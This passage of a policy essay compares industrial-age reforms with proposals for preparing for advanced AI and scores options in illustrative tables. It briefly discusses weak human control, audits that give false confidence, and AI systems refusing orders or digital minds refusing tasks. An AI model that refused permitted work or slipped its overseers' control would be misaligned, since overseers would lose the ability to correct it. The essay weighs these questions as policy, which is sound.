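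The British record gives little reason to think sabotage would work. Owners of profitable power looms soon replaced the ones that rioters broke. AI companies have far more money than those mill owners, and an attack would give them a good excuse for greater secrecy. Unlike most Luddites, opponents today can vote, sue, strike and refuse to work for a company. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers soon form a union and refuse to cross agreed lines, since they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

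### Redesigning the economy or the state

If AI does almost all useful work, taxes on wages will raise little money and most people will be unable to earn a living from their labour. Modest reforms may then not be enough. A government could take over the leading AI companies, pay everyone an income from their profits, and decide democratically what the machines should produce. Marx and Engels made the same promise, but the argument for it is stronger in this case because machines in their day still needed workers.

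The worst outcome is also the one Bakunin described. A government that owned all the advanced AI and paid everyone's income could punish critics by cutting off their money, and would have little to fear from strikes. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about merging AI development into a single project, which would remove the pressure to race but make it easier for a few people to take power.

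Owen's failure at New Harmony is a reason to test such ideas on a small scale, since the settlers could leave when the village failed and the people of a whole country could not. A country can try a public fund, a publicly owned data centre or a guaranteed income in one region without giving up elections or private employers. A fast transition might leave no time for trials later, which is a reason to begin them now rather than give irreversible power to whoever is in office.

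### MacAskill and Moorhouse's list

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early where a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or where a chance to act will disappear. They don't think people should prepare for everything. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, years of searching for drugs without it will make little difference. They also argue that most preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary.

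| Action worth starting early | Nearest industrial precedent | Where the precedent breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun | The 1848 rule that let the government impose a health board where deaths passed 23 per 1,000 | Companies hold the figures |
| Help public servants use advanced AI | Giving factory inspectors assistants and wider powers | Officials may come to depend on the companies they regulate |
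| Build AI tools for checking facts and forecasting | Public registers of deaths | A register cannot flatter its reader |
| Put more responsible people in charge | Wider voting rights | Voters don't choose the heads of companies |
| Spread chips, data centres and access to AI among many countries and groups | The end of the ban on exporting machines | Wider access also helps people who would misuse AI |
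| Agree to share power before anyone wins | Extensions of the vote | Rulers usually gave way under threat |
| Slow the fastest period of change | The ten-hour law | Countries would have to agree |
| Decide what AI should do when its instructions conflict | None | A loom could not refuse an order |
| Set rules for claiming resources in space | None among the factory-age reforms | Earlier land grabs are a warning, not a model |
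| Set rules for digital minds | None | Nobody knows whether they can suffer |

The 1848 rule is a useful model for the first action. The threshold could be the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest as one possible sign. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for officials to keep explaining away bad news. But the health boards of 1848 could still avoid building anything, so the threshold should trigger a specific duty.

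The case for sharing power early rests on uncertainty about who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after an intelligence explosion, but could have a guaranteed 20% share instead. The expected share is the same, but most countries would prefer the guarantee because the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving them with nothing. However, the winner may then break its promise to share. The poor faced the same problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where the vote solved it, but an agreement between countries has no obvious equivalent.

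Conflicting instructions to AI systems are a new problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it must obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. A government that replaced its officials with obedient AI systems would lose the protection that comes from people refusing illegal orders. It would be safer to decide how these systems should respond to such orders before they replace officials, though a system that refuses too readily could become hard to control.

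Deciding how to treat digital minds is even harder. Campaigners against slavery and cruelty to animals also asked people to care about those whom the law did not protect. But enslaved people could describe what was happening to them, and an injured horse behaves much like an injured person. An AI system may describe pain because its training data contained such descriptions, so its reports are weaker evidence that it is suffering. Digital minds can also be copied, so if each copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies could win an election.

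MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend research before broad rights, and some minimum standards, such as letting digital minds that may be sentient refuse tasks and say they want to leave their situation. Research is a low-risk precaution. Decisions about full legal rights are much riskier, because ignoring minds that can suffer could be a terrible wrong, while giving property and votes to systems that can't suffer could transfer power away from people without benefiting anyone.

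### A worked test

The next table tests whether four options are robustly beneficial, meaning they help, or at least do no serious harm, in every plausible future. The scores are invented for illustration. Each compares an option with doing nothing, which scores zero. A score of −3 or worse counts as serious harm. The average treats the three futures as equally likely.

| Option | Slow change | Fast change under control | Fast change with weak control | Average | Largest regret |
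|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and shared safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Support for displaced workers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Compulsory slowdown, starting now | −3 | −2 | 8 | 1.0 | 9 |
| State takeover of AI and incomes | −6 | 7 | −5 | −1.3 | 13 |

Inspection and support for workers pass. The slowdown fails because in a slow future it delays useful technology for little benefit. The takeover would be the best option if change were fast and people kept control, but it does serious harm in the other two futures. Support for workers has the best average and inspection has the smallest regret. A government can do both, but if it chose only one, it would have to decide whether the average or the regret matters more.

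The ranking depends heavily on the numbers, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Inspection | Worker support | Slowdown | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.3 |
| Weak control is 50% likely, the other futures 25% each | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | −2.3 |
| Only careful companies slow down, so the slowdown scores −2 under weak control | 2.0 | 2.7 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
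| Delayed cures cost more, so the slowdown scores −6 under fast, controlled change | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Audits give false confidence, so inspection scores −3 under weak control | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.3 |

The slowdown has the best average once the chance of weak control passes about 46%, if the other two futures remain equally likely. Many people who want a slowdown think the chance is at least that high, so they and their opponents may disagree less about values than about this probability. The slowdown fails the robustness test at any probability, because the test is applied to each future separately. Someone who is nearly certain that control will be weak could reasonably reply that the slow future is too implausible to count.

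Inspection can also do serious harm when it is most needed, if auditors approve dangerous systems and governments relax as a result. A modern version of the 1802 Act would therefore be an unsafe first step if it persuaded people that the problem was under control.

A better-designed slowdown might pass. Parliament or Congress could enact a law now that limits AI research only after an agreed warning sign appears, and that expires unless lawmakers renew it. In a slow future the law would never take effect, so it might score 0. It might score −1 if change were fast but under control, and 6 if control were weak, since it would start later than an immediate slowdown. Its average would be 1.7, with no serious harm in any of the three futures. But if companies could hide the warning sign from inspectors, the law would never take effect and all three scores would be 0.
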